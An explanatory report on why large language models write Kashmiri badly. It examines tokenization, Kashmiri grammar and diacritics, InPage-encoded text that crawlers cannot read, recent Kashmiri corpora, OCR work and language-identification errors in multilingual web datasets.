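# Why large language models write Kashmiri and other low-resource languages badly: training data and model design

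## How a language model learns a language, and what goes wrong in Kashmiri

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, each time picking a likely next piece. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. They write fluent English but much weaker Kashmiri, a language with a written literature several centuries old and about seven million speakers, most of them in the Kashmir Valley. One explanation is that the models learn from text that contains very little good Kashmiri. Another is that developers build the models in ways that suit English and other widely written languages and put Kashmiri at a disadvantage. The remedy would be to collect more good Kashmiri text in the first case and to build models differently in the second.

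### Predicting the next token

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte, the small unit of computer storage that holds one English letter or half of most Arabic letters. The sentence "He sent you to Jammu" might become He / sent / you / to / Jam / mu. The first four words are common enough in English to have their own tokens, while the city name "Jammu" is split in two. The tokenizer can use only the tokens on a fixed list, its vocabulary, which developers create before training by counting which strings of characters appear most often in a sample of text. A string that is rare in the sample gets no entry, so the tokenizer represents it with smaller tokens.

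Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a huge body of text, and at every position it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Suppose the text so far is "He sent you" and the model gives "to" a probability of 0.5. The next token is in fact "to", so the training program charges a penalty of −ln 0.5, about 0.7. Had the model given "to" only 0.01, the penalty would have been 4.6. For a whole text the penalties add up:

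L = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t. After each batch of text the training program shifts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, by a tiny amount in the direction that makes L smaller.

Developers don't give the model any grammar rules. It learns to write "he sends" rather than "he send" because the correct form appears many times in the training text, and each occurrence adjusts the parameters slightly. A pattern that occurs in a hundred sentences produces very few of these adjustments, scattered among millions that serve other languages. The model writes by picking a token from the predicted probabilities, adding it to the text and predicting again, so an early mistake becomes part of the context for everything after it.

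### The Kashmiri language

A fair estimate is that Kashmiri has about seven million speakers, though most of that figure comes from a count that is fifteen years old. India's 2011 census, in its *Abstract of Speakers' Strength of Languages and Mother Tongues*, recorded 6,797,587 people under Kashmiri, including speakers of smaller varieties such as Siraji and Kishtwari; 6,554,369 named Kashmiri itself. Up to 350,000 more declared it in Pakistan's 2017 census. The Indian census recorded 50.8 million speakers of Urdu, a related language that Kashmiri speakers encounter throughout public life.

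Kashmiri's official script is a modified form of Perso-Arabic. Some Kashmiri Hindus use Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Kashmir Times' *Kashmiri Language In a Digital Void* says that most Kashmiri on the web is in Roman letters, which each writer spells by ear, but it gives no count. A program that compares characters treats the same word in three scripts as three unrelated strings, so a small body of text is split into smaller ones. Developers differ in which scripts they include. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), on Google's translation models, lists Kashmiri and Kashmiri in Devanagari as separate entries. The training corpus released with *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) covers all 22 of India's scheduled languages but includes Kashmiri only in Perso-Arabic.

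Urdu writers leave out most short vowels. The Kashmiri convention is to write nearly all of them, many as diacritics, marks above or below the letters. Quite a lot hangs on these marks. The three words below have the same three letters, and only the mark on the second letter differs:

| Written | Read | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| گَگُر | gagur | rat (male) |
| گَگٕر | gagür | rat (female) |
| گَگَر | gagar | rats |

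Kashmiri also differs from its relatives in word order. Its finite verb, the one that carries the tense, comes second in the clause, roughly as in German. According to Bhatt's *Word order and case in Kashmiri* (1994), this distinguishes it from all other Indo-Aryan languages, the family that includes Hindi, Urdu and Bengali. Butt's *The Structure of Urdu* gives the Urdu order as subject, object, verb. Both orders appear in a scene from Maryam's *Is Kashmiri Becoming a Ghost in Its Own Homeland?* A grandmother in Srinagar asks in Kashmiri, "kyah chukh karaan?", word for word "what are-you doing", and her grandson replies in Urdu, "main game khel raha hoon", "I game playing am".

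Case marking is harder, because it changes with the tense. Hook and Koul, in *Kashmiri -n*, give this pair, here in their Roman transcription:

| Kashmiri | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| su sooz-yi-y tsye jom | he / will-send + ending for "you" (dative) / you (dative) / Jammu | He'll send you to Jammu. |
| temy suuzu-kh tsi jom | he (ergative) / sent + ending for "you" (nominative) / you (nominative) / Jammu | He sent you to Jammu. |

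In the past tense, the subject of a transitive verb takes a special form, the ergative, so *su* becomes *temy*. Linguists call a language split-ergative if it does this only in some tenses. The object also changes, from dative *tsye* to nominative *tsi*, and so does the verb ending that refers to it. Only *jom* stays the same. In English, only the verb changes, from "will send" to "sent". The form of the Kashmiri object also depends on the person of the subject. "I'll send you to Jammu" is in the future tense but uses *tsi*, because the subject is "I".

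All this multiplies word forms. *KS-PRET-5M* (Malik and Nissar, 2026), a paper on a Kashmiri text collection, notes that one dictionary word commonly has dozens of inflected forms, and that 47.4% of the distinct forms in the collection occur exactly once. That figure partly reflects misspellings and the many rare words found in every language. Still, next-token training can teach a model very little about a form that occurs only once.

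### What goes wrong

Malik (2026) gives the fullest description of the failures in *KS-LIT-3M*. Malik writes that leading models, when prompted for Kashmiri, get the grammar wrong, use vocabulary inconsistently and systematically misplace diacritics, so that native speakers find the result incomprehensible or misleading. The description is useful because Malik works with Kashmiri text, but it includes no sample outputs or error counts, so readers cannot tell how common the errors are. It also dates from January 2026, and models have improved since. In November, Wani (2026) reported in *Kashmiri Enters the AI Era with a New Translation Initiative* that Kashmiri was still poorly represented in everyday technology. The article covered the launch of Kashmiri.ai, a free service that translates from English.

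A made-up example gives an idea of the grammatical part. The following sentence is constructed for illustration and is not the output of any model:

*su tsye jom suuzu-kh* (he / you (dative) / Jammu / sent)

Every word in the sentence is Kashmiri, and the intended meaning is "He sent you to Jammu". But the subject and object take the forms used with the future tense, and the verb comes at the end, as it would in Urdu. A single wrong diacritic can change *gagur* ("rat") to *gagar* ("rats"). Malik and Nissar observe that native readers manage well enough when casual writers omit diacritics. A wrong diacritic is worse than a missing one because it spells a different word.

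People also say that models start a text in Kashmiri and drift into Urdu, the bigger language. This would be unsurprising, since the two languages share a script and many words, but the evidence is indirect. Malik reports Urdu and Hindi mixed into Kashmiri web pages, which models learn from. It is natural to guess that models also mix these languages into their Kashmiri, but it is still a guess.

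### What "low-resource" means

Researchers call Kashmiri a low-resource language, which means that there is little machine-readable text or other material to train on, regardless of how many people speak it. Pashto, for example, has 60 million speakers, but Rahman (2026), in *PashtoCorp*, still describes it as severely underrepresented in language technology. Kashmir Times points out that Urdu, Hindi and English became the languages of administration and schooling in Kashmir, so a person may speak Kashmiri all day and hardly ever write it. The largest text corpus in LDC-IL's *Corpora and Technological Resources for Kashmiri*, an official Indian inventory last updated in January 2025, has 466,054 words, about the length of *The Lord of the Rings*.

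The best-known attempt to grade languages in this way is a 2020 paper by Pratik Joshi and colleagues, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*. It sorted languages into six classes, numbered 0 to 5, by how much plain text each had and how much labelled text, meaning text with tags or answers that people added for training. Languages in class 0 had almost none of either, and those in class 5, including English, had plenty of both. The classes are now mostly of historical interest because they predate today's models and a language's position can change whenever someone releases a large corpus.

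### The two explanations

Malik argues that the root cause is "not algorithmic but data-driven". Models learn a language from exposure to text, and they get little good Kashmiri because most professionally published Kashmiri of recent decades is stored in files made with InPage, a desktop publishing program whose encoding web crawlers cannot read. The Kashmiri that crawlers do find often lacks diacritics or mixes languages. Malik and Nissar add that the writing exists but the tools to recover it were missing. The best support for this view is that the same model that fails in Kashmiri writes good English, so its design evidently works when there is enough text. Malik also points to Urdu, which models handle well and which moved earlier to Unicode, the standard character numbering that any program can read.

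Malik relies too heavily on the comparison with Urdu. The languages differ in more than the amount of text available, since Urdu has a different word order and omits most of the vowel marks that cause trouble in Kashmiri. Model-written Urdu is also flawed. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), annotators reviewed 93 Urdu stories by three models. Language errors made up the largest share of the problems they found, and grammar errors were the most common kind.

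According to the design explanation, models write Kashmiri badly because developers make decisions with the big languages in mind. One such decision is the choice of tokenizer. Malik and Nissar themselves measured 2.4 tokens per Kashmiri word with the tokenizer of MuRIL, a Google model for Indian languages, and they attribute the high figure to a vocabulary that lacks Kashmiri letters combined with their marks. Another is to have one model with a fixed number of parameters serve a hundred languages, so that an adjustment that improves its Hindi may worsen its Kashmiri. On this view, more Kashmiri text would improve a model's Kashmiri, but by less than the same amount of text would improve a language that the design favours. The Urdu stories offer some support, since all three models made spelling errors and *Multilingual in Name Only?* attributes them to tokenization. That inference is shaky,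 because three models that learned from the same misspelt web pages would also make the same mistakes.

Much of the disagreement depends on what "architecture" means. In the narrow sense, it is the structure of the neural network, such as the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. A Transformer's parameters start out as random numbers, so it contains no English or Kashmiri before training. If "not algorithmic" means only that a Transformer could learn Kashmiri from enough text, few people would object. Model design is much broader and covers everything developers choose other than the text, including the architecture, model size, tokenizer, training objective and the way languages share one model. The claim that the problem is data and not architecture could therefore well be true even if other design choices are partly responsible.

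The tokenizer is hard to classify as a problem of either training data or model design. Developers choose it, but they build its vocabulary from a sample of text, and MuRIL's vocabulary presumably lacks Kashmiri forms because the sample contained so little Kashmiri. Collecting more Kashmiri text afterwards does not fix this unless developers also extend or replace the vocabulary. Although Malik and Nissar emphasize data, they recommend a new tokenizer as well as more text.

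### Comparisons that could decide the matter

To test the data explanation, researchers would train the same network, with the same tokenizer, on more Kashmiri or cleaner Kashmiri and see how much the writing improves. They could also train it on only as much English as there is Kashmiri text. If the English came out just as broken, scarcity alone would be enough to cause the damage. To test the design explanation, they would keep the Kashmiri text the same and change the tokenizer, or compare a model for one language with a model for many. The effects of data and design may be hard to separate, because a better tokenizer might make no difference with three million words of text but a large difference with three hundred million.

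Published studies on Kashmiri tend to change several things at once. In *Bolbosh*, Ashraf, Zargar and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads Kashmiri text aloud and asked 32 native speakers to rate it from 1 to 5. An existing multilingual system scored 1.86, theirs 3.63 and recordings of human speakers 4.61. The team trained on 69 hours of Kashmiri speech, extended the system's list of symbols to 272 to cover Kashmiri letters and diacritics, and used a different network from the existing system's. The ratings therefore cannot show which of these changes produced the large gain.

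Faizaniqbal's *ks_byte_lm SpaceByte v1* comes closer to testing design alone. It is a small model trained on Kashmiri that reads and writes bytes, so it can't be hurt by gaps in a vocabulary of word pieces. Its developer says that it produces "Kashmiri-looking text" which can be incomplete or weak in meaning. This is roughly what we would expect if training data were the problem, since the sentences still make poor sense without the tokenizer problem. However, a model this small might make poor sense in any language, and there is no matching model with an ordinary tokenizer, trained on the same text, to compare it with.

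## Where Kashmiri text exists and why little of it reaches training sets

Faizaniqbal's byte model was trained on about five million words, which is close to all the human-written Kashmiri that anyone has published for training models, but only a fraction of what Kashmiris have written. Kashmiri presses publish novels, poetry, newspapers, university monographs and religious commentaries, and older verse survives in manuscripts. Very little of this is on the web as text. According to the Leipzig Corpora Collection's *Corpus Information for Kashmiri* (2017), a corpus drawn from 230 web addresses contained 4,749 tokens (here, roughly words), or about two sentences per address.

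### Why a web crawler cannot read an InPage file

Much pretraining text comes from crawlers, programs that download web pages and follow their links to other pages. Each page arrives as bytes, and Unicode determines which characters the bytes stand for. The word گَگُر (*gagur*, "rat") consists of five Unicode characters, in this order: the letter گ, the mark for *a*, گ again, the mark for *u*, and the letter ر. Any program that follows the standard can recover the word, whatever font the page uses.

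Kashmiri publishers instead adopted InPage in the 1990s because it could set Nastaliq, the sloping style that Kashmiri and Urdu readers expect in print. The shape and height of a Nastaliq letter depend on its neighbours, and early Unicode software handled this badly. According to The New Publishing Standard, a trade news site, InPage avoided this problem by storing thousands of ready-made letter combinations. Unicode also lacked some characters that Kashmiri needs. In *Proposal to add two Kashmiri characters*, Anderson, Pournader and colleagues (2009) were still asking for two more "in order to fully represent the Kashmiri language".

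Most InPage files presumably stay on publishers' computers, where crawlers can't reach them. When publishers do put articles online, they may post them as images, which give a text crawler nothing to collect. Early versions of InPage could export only images, and Urdu newspapers kept posting images well into the Unicode era, as The New Publishing Standard reports. If someone uploads the InPage file itself, software that reads it as Unicode gets gibberish, because InPage uses its own character codes, which Malik found interleaved with position data and formatting.

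### Why conversion loses diacritics

Programs that convert InPage files to Unicode have existed for years. CLE, a Pakistani centre for language engineering, offers one for Urdu. The simplest kind uses a table that matches each InPage code to a Unicode character. This works tolerably for Urdu, whose writers leave out most diacritical marks anyway.

Converting text from the sequence of codes alone fails for Kashmiri, for two reasons that follow from Malik's account of the format. The link between a mark and its letter seems to depend partly on position data, so the converter cannot always tell which letter a mark belongs to. Some Kashmiri characters also never occur in Urdu documents, so a conversion table made for Urdu has no entry for them. Malik reports that earlier tools produced text with marks missing, misplaced or attached to the wrong letter. If a converter drops the second mark from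 *gagur*, *gagür* and *gagar*, all three become گَگر, and a model can no longer learn the difference between a male rat, a female rat and several rats.

Malik therefore wrote a new converter. It reconstructs which marks go with which letter, puts them in the order Unicode requires, adds entries for the Kashmiri characters and automatically compares the result with reference images of the original. Malik and Nissar call the recovered text high-fidelity. They may well be right, but neither paper gives an error rate for the converter.

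### What the two collections contain

*KS-LIT-3M*, released in January 2026, contains 3,091,180 words of literature, journalism, scholarship and religious writing from InPage files, mostly from the 1990s to the 2010s. Malik cleaned the text in four stages. The first used language detection to remove English sentences. The second gave characters that look identical the same Unicode representation, the third made the spacing consistent, and the fourth flagged passages that seemed to have converted badly so that a person could correct or delete them.

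*KS-PRET-5M* followed in April with 5,090,244 words, or 12.13 million tokens as counted by MuRIL's tokenizer. Malik and Nissar drew on a wider range of InPage material and on news sites, blogs and institutional websites already in Unicode. They cleaned the text in eleven stages. The first eight repair broken characters, remove page markup, web addresses, phone numbers, emoji, every word in Roman letters and every long string of Western digits, and tidy the spaces. The ninth drops any line in which fewer than 85% of the non-space characters are in Arabic script. The last two remove exact duplicates and shuffle what remains.

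Malik and Nissar report an average of 99.65% Arabic-script characters after cleaning, and only 146 Devanagari characters in the whole collection. These figures measure only script. Urdu uses the same Unicode block, so a line entirely in Urdu would score 100%, as would a Kashmiri line with every diacritic wrong. Neither paper describes a step for removing Urdu, although Malik names Urdu mixing as a common fault of Kashmiri web pages. The risk of leftover Urdu is small for edited books and larger for the web portion.

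The filters also remove real Kashmiri. They discard all text in Devanagari and in Roman letters, and according to Kashmir Times, most Kashmiri on the web is in Roman letters. They also delete single Roman words from otherwise good sentences. An English equivalent would be "She works for Google in Srinagar" becoming "She works for in Srinagar".

*KS-LIT-3M* has 131,607 distinct word forms, about 43 for every thousand words. The further two million words in *KS-PRET-5M* added some 164,000 new forms, or 82 per thousand. This is a little odd, since new forms normally become rarer as a collection grows because the common words are already in it. Academic and journalistic vocabulary may account for part of the jump, but misspellings and words run together by a missing space would also raise the count. The added text probably has both a wider vocabulary and more errors than the first collection.

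The Linguistic Data Consortium for Indian Languages (LDC-IL), an Indian government body, built its Kashmiri corpus by a slower method. Its staff typed the text into Unicode from 108 books, newspapers and magazines, so no converter could damage the marks. *A Gold Standard Kashmiri Raw Text Corpus* (Ramamoorthy, Choudhary and Bhat, 2019) describes the collection, which has 466,054 words and is about 86% literary. *KS-PRET-5M* is eleven times larger. The other text in LDC-IL's inventory adds little: 51,128 words from a ministry programme, 12,464 words of parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) from the national translation mission Bhashini, and 52,728 tokens from OPUS, a public collection of translations.

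### How small five million words is

Malik and Nissar understate the gap when they write that their collection, *KS-PRET-5M*, is an order of magnitude (about ten times) smaller than those for Hindi and Bengali. According to *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, FineWeb2, a public collection of web text, has 11.17 billion words of Hindi, about 2,200 times as many as *KS-PRET-5M*. The Hindi corpus in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) holds about 90 billion tokens, some 7,400 times as many as *KS-PRET-5M*. Bengali has 138.9 billion tokens of machine-translated text alone.

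Neither paper estimates how much Kashmiri text remains unrecovered in InPage files. Even if it were a hundred times what Malik and Nissar have recovered, Kashmiri would have about 500 million words, and a single web collection of Hindi would still be over twenty times larger.

Token counts for a recent open model give an idea of how little weight Kashmiri carries in training. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA describes training the larger model, Super, on 1 trillion tokens with an even larger model as its teacher, and then on another 100 billion, of which 10 billion were in Indian languages. Those 10 billion came partly from ordinary text and partly from a pool of 2,825.6 billion machine-translated tokens. Kashmiri makes up 33.1 billion of that pool, or 1.2%. NVIDIA does not state how much Kashmiri the model received, so the share has to be a guess:

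| Assumption | Kashmiri tokens | Share of 1.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 billion Indian-language tokens had the same mix as the pool | about 117 million | 0.011% |
| The model read all of *KS-PRET-5M* once and no other Kashmiri | 12.13 million | 0.0011% |

The first row probably overstates Kashmiri's share, because NVIDIA's account of this stage concentrates on twelve larger languages that do not include Kashmiri. The second row is equivalent to about one token in 90,000. Neither row counts the text used to train the model's predecessor, and a different tokenizer would change the counts somewhat, but no reasonable correction would bring Kashmiri near 1%.

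The 33.1 billion translated tokens that NVIDIA and the Indian research lab AI4Bharat released in October 2026 amount to about 2,700 times the tokens in *KS-PRET-5M*, which had been billed as the largest public pretraining dataset for Kashmiri. Quantity is therefore no longer the obstacle, but it is unclear whether the text is good Kashmiri. A translation model produced it from English documents, and a second model, Gemma 4, scored it. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well those scores agree with the judgement of native speakers. Neither the training experiments nor the benchmark used to compare translation models included Kashmiri. If the translation model misplaces diacritics or leans towards Urdu word order, a model trained on its output will learn the same errors, reinforced across 20 million documents.

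### Do the papers show that data is the cause?

Malik presents *KS-LIT-3M* as a direct response to the shortage of data. Both papers show that edited Kashmiri exists in a format that crawlers miss, and that a good part of it is recoverable. Neither trains or tests a language model, so neither shows whether a model would write well after training on this text. Malik expects models trained on the collection to be substantially more fluent, but concedes that a model trained on it alone would fall short of models with much larger corpora. These predictions are reasonable, but evidence for the "not algorithmic" claim would have to come from an experiment.

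Faizaniqbal trained a byte-level model from scratch on 5,074,066 words. The word count and file size match *KS-PRET-5M* so closely that it is almost certainly the same text. On text held back from training, the model predicted 76% of the next bytes correctly. That figure overstates its ability, because a Kashmiri letter usually takes two bytes and the first nearly always has one of only four values. Measured by whole words, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 849 equally likely candidates. Its score on the held-back text also got slightly worse before training ended, which usually means a model has begun to memorise its training text. A shortage of text would cause this, but it eventually happens to any model that is trained for long enough. The only sample output on the model's page is identical to the prompt, so readers cannot judge the model's writing.

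There is a further problem with using *KS-PRET-5M* to teach a model to write. Malik and Nissar shuffle the text at random before joining it into one continuous stream. They do not specify what they shuffle, but they filter the text line by line two stages earlier and only remove duplicates in between, so the units are apparently lines. Depending on how the files were laid out, a line could be a paragraph, a sentence or half a couplet. Take a story with these three lines:

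- A rat ran into the kitchen.
- Grandmother picked up the broom.
- It hid behind the stove.

After the shuffle, "It hid behind the stove" might follow a line about a road tender. The model can still learn case endings, verb position and diacritics from the intact sentence, but it cannot learn that "it" is the rat. Training even encourages the model to ignore earlier lines, since they never help to predict the next one. Malik and Nissar recommend the single stream because it lets a model fill its whole context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once, but after the shuffle the window is filled with unrelated lines. Removing duplicates may also do some damage, because if it too works by line, the refrain of a poem survives only once in the entire collection.

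Malik does not mention any shuffling in *KS-LIT-3M*, so this older, smaller collection is probably better for connected prose. The two collections could also be used in a useful experiment that compares training on the same sentences in order and shuffled. For now, someone who trains a model on *KS-PRET-5M* and gets incoherent paragraphs could not tell whether the cause was too little Kashmiri text or the loss of its original order.

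### Reading printed pages

Where no InPage file survives, the only source is the printed page, which a computer needs optical character recognition (OCR) to read. In *From Zero to OCR*, Iqbal, Malik and Pervaiz (2026) checked the documentation of six widely used OCR engines, including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's, and found that none lists Kashmiri, though five list Urdu.

The team then built its own system. They had no labelled photographs of Kashmiri pages, so they made artificial ones by drawing known Kashmiri text in four fonts, which gave them the correct text for every image. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. If the system reads گَگُر without its second mark, it makes one error in five characters, or 20%.

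| Test pages | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Artificial pages | 10.0% |
| Pages displayed in a web browser | 13.5% |
| Pages from a typeset book | 18.45% |
| Degraded historical documents | 49.8% |

Kashmiri words average a little over four characters, so the rate for book pages means roughly four errors in every five words. Text like that would do more harm than good in a training set unless people corrected it first, and the system cannot yet produce usable text from the historical pages. Iqbal and colleagues advise against using it for archives without adapting it to real images.

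Two of their findings bear on the dispute between data and design. In one test, they changed only the software that drew the pages, keeping the text, font, trained recognizer and settings the same, and the error rate fell from 35.2% to 10.2%. The first method, a common way of preparing Arabic text for display, had stripped out the Kashmiri diacritics, so the recognizer was penalized for missing marks that were not on the page. The lower rate therefore reflects a corrected measurement, not better reading. The test shows how easily tools made for Arabic corrupt Kashmiri text without an error message, much as the old InPage converters did.

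The other finding is that the choice of network mattered little, while other design choices, such as reading words instead of lines and widening the margins around each word, mattered a great deal. Early versions read a whole line at a time. A convolutional recurrent network stalled at an error rate of 41.2%, and replacing it with PARSeq, a newer Transformer-based design, raised the rate to 47.6%. This seems to support Malik's view that the algorithm is not to blame, but more text of the same kind would hardly have helped the line recognizer either, because it did about as badly on its own training images as on new ones. Reading single words helped because neighbouring words overlap in Nastaliq. Wider margins, which brought the diacritics back into the picture, then halved the error from 37.0% to 18.5% with no retraining, and further training on more realistic images cut it to 6.75%. OCR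 is a different task from writing, so the result does not carry over directly to language models.

### Missing tools and missing text

Malik and Nissar conclude that the constraint has been a lack of tools rather than a lack of text. If so, the scarcity is a product of neglect and could have been remedied earlier. There is good reason to think this. Lawey and Mehdi's *Development of A Unicode Compliant Kashmiri Font*, published in a linguistics journal, describes work on something as basic as a typeface. A software company would have done that work for a language with more commercial appeal. An opinion piece in Kashmir Times accuses successive governments of failing to fund standard Unicode fonts, Kashmiri menus in operating systems or training in how to use them, and calls the official digitisation of manuscripts a trickle. People who find the keyboard awkward switch to Roman letters, so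 collections like *KS-PRET-5M* leave out their writing. TIME has reported the same habit among young writers of Urdu.

Collecting Kashmiri text takes little money. Malik and Nissar had no outside funding, yet they assembled eleven times as much text as the official corpus. Malik also co-wrote the OCR study. Since so much of the language's digital text depends on a few volunteers, the limit on its supply was probably not technical.

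InPage cannot fully explain the shortage, though. CLE describes it as the most widely used software for Urdu newspapers, magazines and books, yet models write far better Urdu than Kashmiri. Malik points out that Pashto also has a large literature in InPage, yet Rahman collected 1.25 billion words of Pashto from existing datasets and 32 purpose-built web scrapers. That is about 21 words for each of the language's 60 million speakers, compared with 0.7 Kashmiri words per speaker in *KS-PRET-5M*. Some of the difference reflects Rahman's effort, and a similar search might find more Kashmiri. But Pashto is also a language of government and schooling in Afghanistan, so people have reasons to write it.

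In some fields, Kashmiri text hardly exists. When LDC-IL set out to cover every category on its standard list, Ramamoorthy and colleagues found plenty of novels, short stories and criticism but very few books on administration, law, physics, chemistry, botany or zoology. Converting existing files cannot fill these gaps. The likely reason for them, given by Kashmir Times, is that offices and schools in Kashmir work in Urdu, Hindi and English. In October 2026, the legislature's Speaker, Abdul Rahim Rather, admitted that a lack of translators was holding back members who wished to speak Kashmiri, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Govt Working on Translator Facility for Kashmiri Language in Assembly*. Debates in Kashmiri would leave a written record on budgets, roads and hospitals, the kind of prose the collections lack.

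The effect of schools and offices not using Kashmiri is harder to prove than the effect of poor tools, since nobody has measured how much more Kashmiri people would write if those institutions used it. Better converters and OCR can bring in novels and old newspapers within a few years, while a change in the language of schooling would take a generation to affect what is printed. Speech may be a faster source. India's public broadcaster has begun to release its Kashmiri radio programmes for AI use, and Akashvani's *Kashmiri News Broadcast* includes bulletins, government advisories and educational programmes. Transcripts would supply connected, modern Kashmiri on subjects that its books seldom cover, provided that someone pays people to type them or builds a speech recognizer that gets the vowels right.

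## Audits of web text labelled as small languages

Typing up broadcasts or converting old InPage files adds a few million words of Kashmiri text at a time. Developers of large models mostly start with copies of the whole web instead and use software to sort the pages by language. The little Kashmiri on the web helps a model only if the software recognises it, and any text the software mistakes for Kashmiri is included too. Researchers who read samples of text sorted this way in other small languages sometimes found that almost none of it was in the language on the label.

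### From crawl to corpus

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built the FineWeb2 collection from 96 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that downloads pages and gives away the copies. Their software skipped a list of adult sites, stripped out the page code and set aside the English pages, about 40% of the total.

A language detector called GlotLID then labelled each remaining page with a language and a script. GlotLID recognises about 1,900 languages by the short strings of letters typical of each ("sch", for instance, points to German). It also gives a confidence score, and the team dropped pages that scored below a threshold they set separately for each language. They then removed near-duplicates, keeping one page from each group of close copies. Filters removed pages that didn't look like normal prose, for example those with repeated lines or fewer than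 two of the language's most common words. Finally, the team put back extra copies of pages from groups that had mostly passed the filters. The finished collection has 5 billion pages in 1,868 combinations of language and script, but 642 of those combinations have 100 pages or fewer.

A wrong label affects every later step. If GlotLID labels a Kashmiri page as Urdu, the Urdu filter keeps the page only if it contains common Urdu words. If a detector has no label for a language, pages in that language are either discarded or labelled as another language.

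### Why rare languages fare worst

The numbers in this example are made up. A crawl contains 3 billion pages, of which 3,000 are in Kashmiri. A detector recognises 95% of the Kashmiri pages and wrongly labels only one in every 100,000 of the other pages as Kashmiri.

| Actual language | Pages in the crawl | Pages labelled Kashmiri |
|---|---|---|
| Kashmiri | 3,000 | 2,850 |
| Any other | 2,999,997,000 | about 30,000 |

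Of the 32,850 pages with a Kashmiri label, only about 9% are in Kashmiri. Penedo and colleagues give the general formula:

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

Here precision is the share of labels that are right, x is the share of the crawl in the language, r is the share of those pages that the detector finds, and f is the share of all other pages that it wrongly gives the label. For a language with 3 million pages, the same detector would produce 2.85 million right labels and 30,000 wrong ones, a precision of 99%. To reach even 90% precision for Kashmiri, it could make only one false label in about ten million pages.

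Measured error rates are much higher than that. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) reports an average false positive rate of 0.006% for GlotLID across 1,351 languages, or six in 100,000. At that rate, precision in the example would drop to 1.6%. The true figure for Kashmiri depends on how much of the web resembles it, since a page of Urdu is more likely to be mistaken for Kashmiri than a page of Finnish is.

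### What the auditors found

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), the best-known audit, covers an older generation of collections. Its 51 volunteers read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language corpora. Fifteen corpora had no usable text, and in 87 less than half the text was usable. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages, so these proportions don't hold for the collections as a whole.

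That choice also explains why earlier users had noticed so few problems. In mC4, a collection of text in 101 languages, 93% of sentences were acceptable when every sentence counted equally, but only 72% when every language counted equally. A developer who checks a few random pages sees mostly acceptable text in English, Russian and Spanish. But much of the text labelled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was in Kinyarwanda, a related language spoken in Rwanda.

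GlotLID has far more labels than the older detectors, which should reduce this sort of mix-up. It has not got rid of it. Penedo and colleagues asked native speakers to check 2,000 random pages in each of three languages:

| Language | Pages in the right language | After a further word filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gilaki | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% |

The further filter uses lists of distinctive words. A word goes on the Gilaki list if at least 85% of its occurrences in the reference texts for all the languages are in Gilaki texts. A page stays in the corpus if it contains any word on the list, so a single quoted word or place name can let through a page in another language. Going by the percentages, 42 of the 2,000 pages were in Gilaki, and the filter kept 40 of them, along with 107 pages in other languages.

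The released Moroccan Arabic corpus has 2.4 million pages, which makes it one of the 80 largest in the collection. If the share found in the audit holds throughout, fewer than 100,000 of those pages are in Moroccan Arabic. Middle High German, which died out around 1500, is also among the 80 largest. Its corpus has 506 million words and takes up more space than the Welsh one. Some medieval German is certainly online, but that much is hard to believe.

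Part of the problem is that developers test detectors on text that is too easy. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues therefore had more than eighty volunteers, mostly language researchers, label the language of real web text, which produced 373,230 lines in 109 languages. They scored detectors from 0 to 100, based on how much of each language's text a detector found and how many of its labels were right. GlotLID scored 96.5 on a standard set of clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines. The two tests cover different languages, so messy text doesn't explain all of the drop. Some of the errors are also forgivable. GlotLID labelled a list of football clubs as Banjar, an Indonesian language, and it is debatable whether "Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F." is in any language. But the team used existing detectors to find pages for the volunteers to label, so the test left out text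 that no detector recognises, and performance on the real web is probably even lower.

GPT-5 was worse than GlotLID at identifying languages, scoring 70.3 against GlotLID's 90.0 on a mixture of test sets covering 1,351 languages. Newer models may well have closed the gap, and GlotLID has an advantage because much of the test text came from Bibles, its main training material for small languages. But speed and cost also matter when there are billions of pages to label, and Penedo and colleagues rule out even language detectors built on Transformers as too slow and expensive to run at a large scale.

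Because GlotLID relies on Bibles, it tends to miss other kinds of text, such as football reports, in languages it has learned from scripture. In 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the pages come from Bible sites or Wikipedia, partly for this reason and often because little else exists. A model trained on these pages would learn a rather formal version of the language.

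Other cleaning methods also have weaknesses for small languages. The software that cleaned *DCAD-2000* (2025), a collection in 2,282 languages, computes eight figures for every page, such as its length, its repetitiveness and the language detector's confidence, and treats pages with unusual values as errors. This is sensible when most of the pages are good, but in the unfiltered Gilaki corpus the unusual pages could well be the ones in Gilaki. More selective cleaning tends to cover only the bigger languages. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), for example, presents a further-filtered version of FineWeb2 in only 20 languages.

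### What is likely to be under the Kashmiri label

There is very little direct evidence on Kashmiri. The volunteers for *CommonLID* marked no Kashmiri lines, and the native speakers who checked FineWeb2 did not look at Kashmiri. Malik and Nissar write that mC4 and two other older collections, CC-100 and ROOTS, contain negligible Kashmiri, but they give no counts. Kashmiri is not among the 80 largest languages in FineWeb2, so it takes up at most 2.39 gigabytes there, the size of the smallest of those 80. This upper limit is very loose, because it is about fifty times the size of *KS-PRET-5M*.

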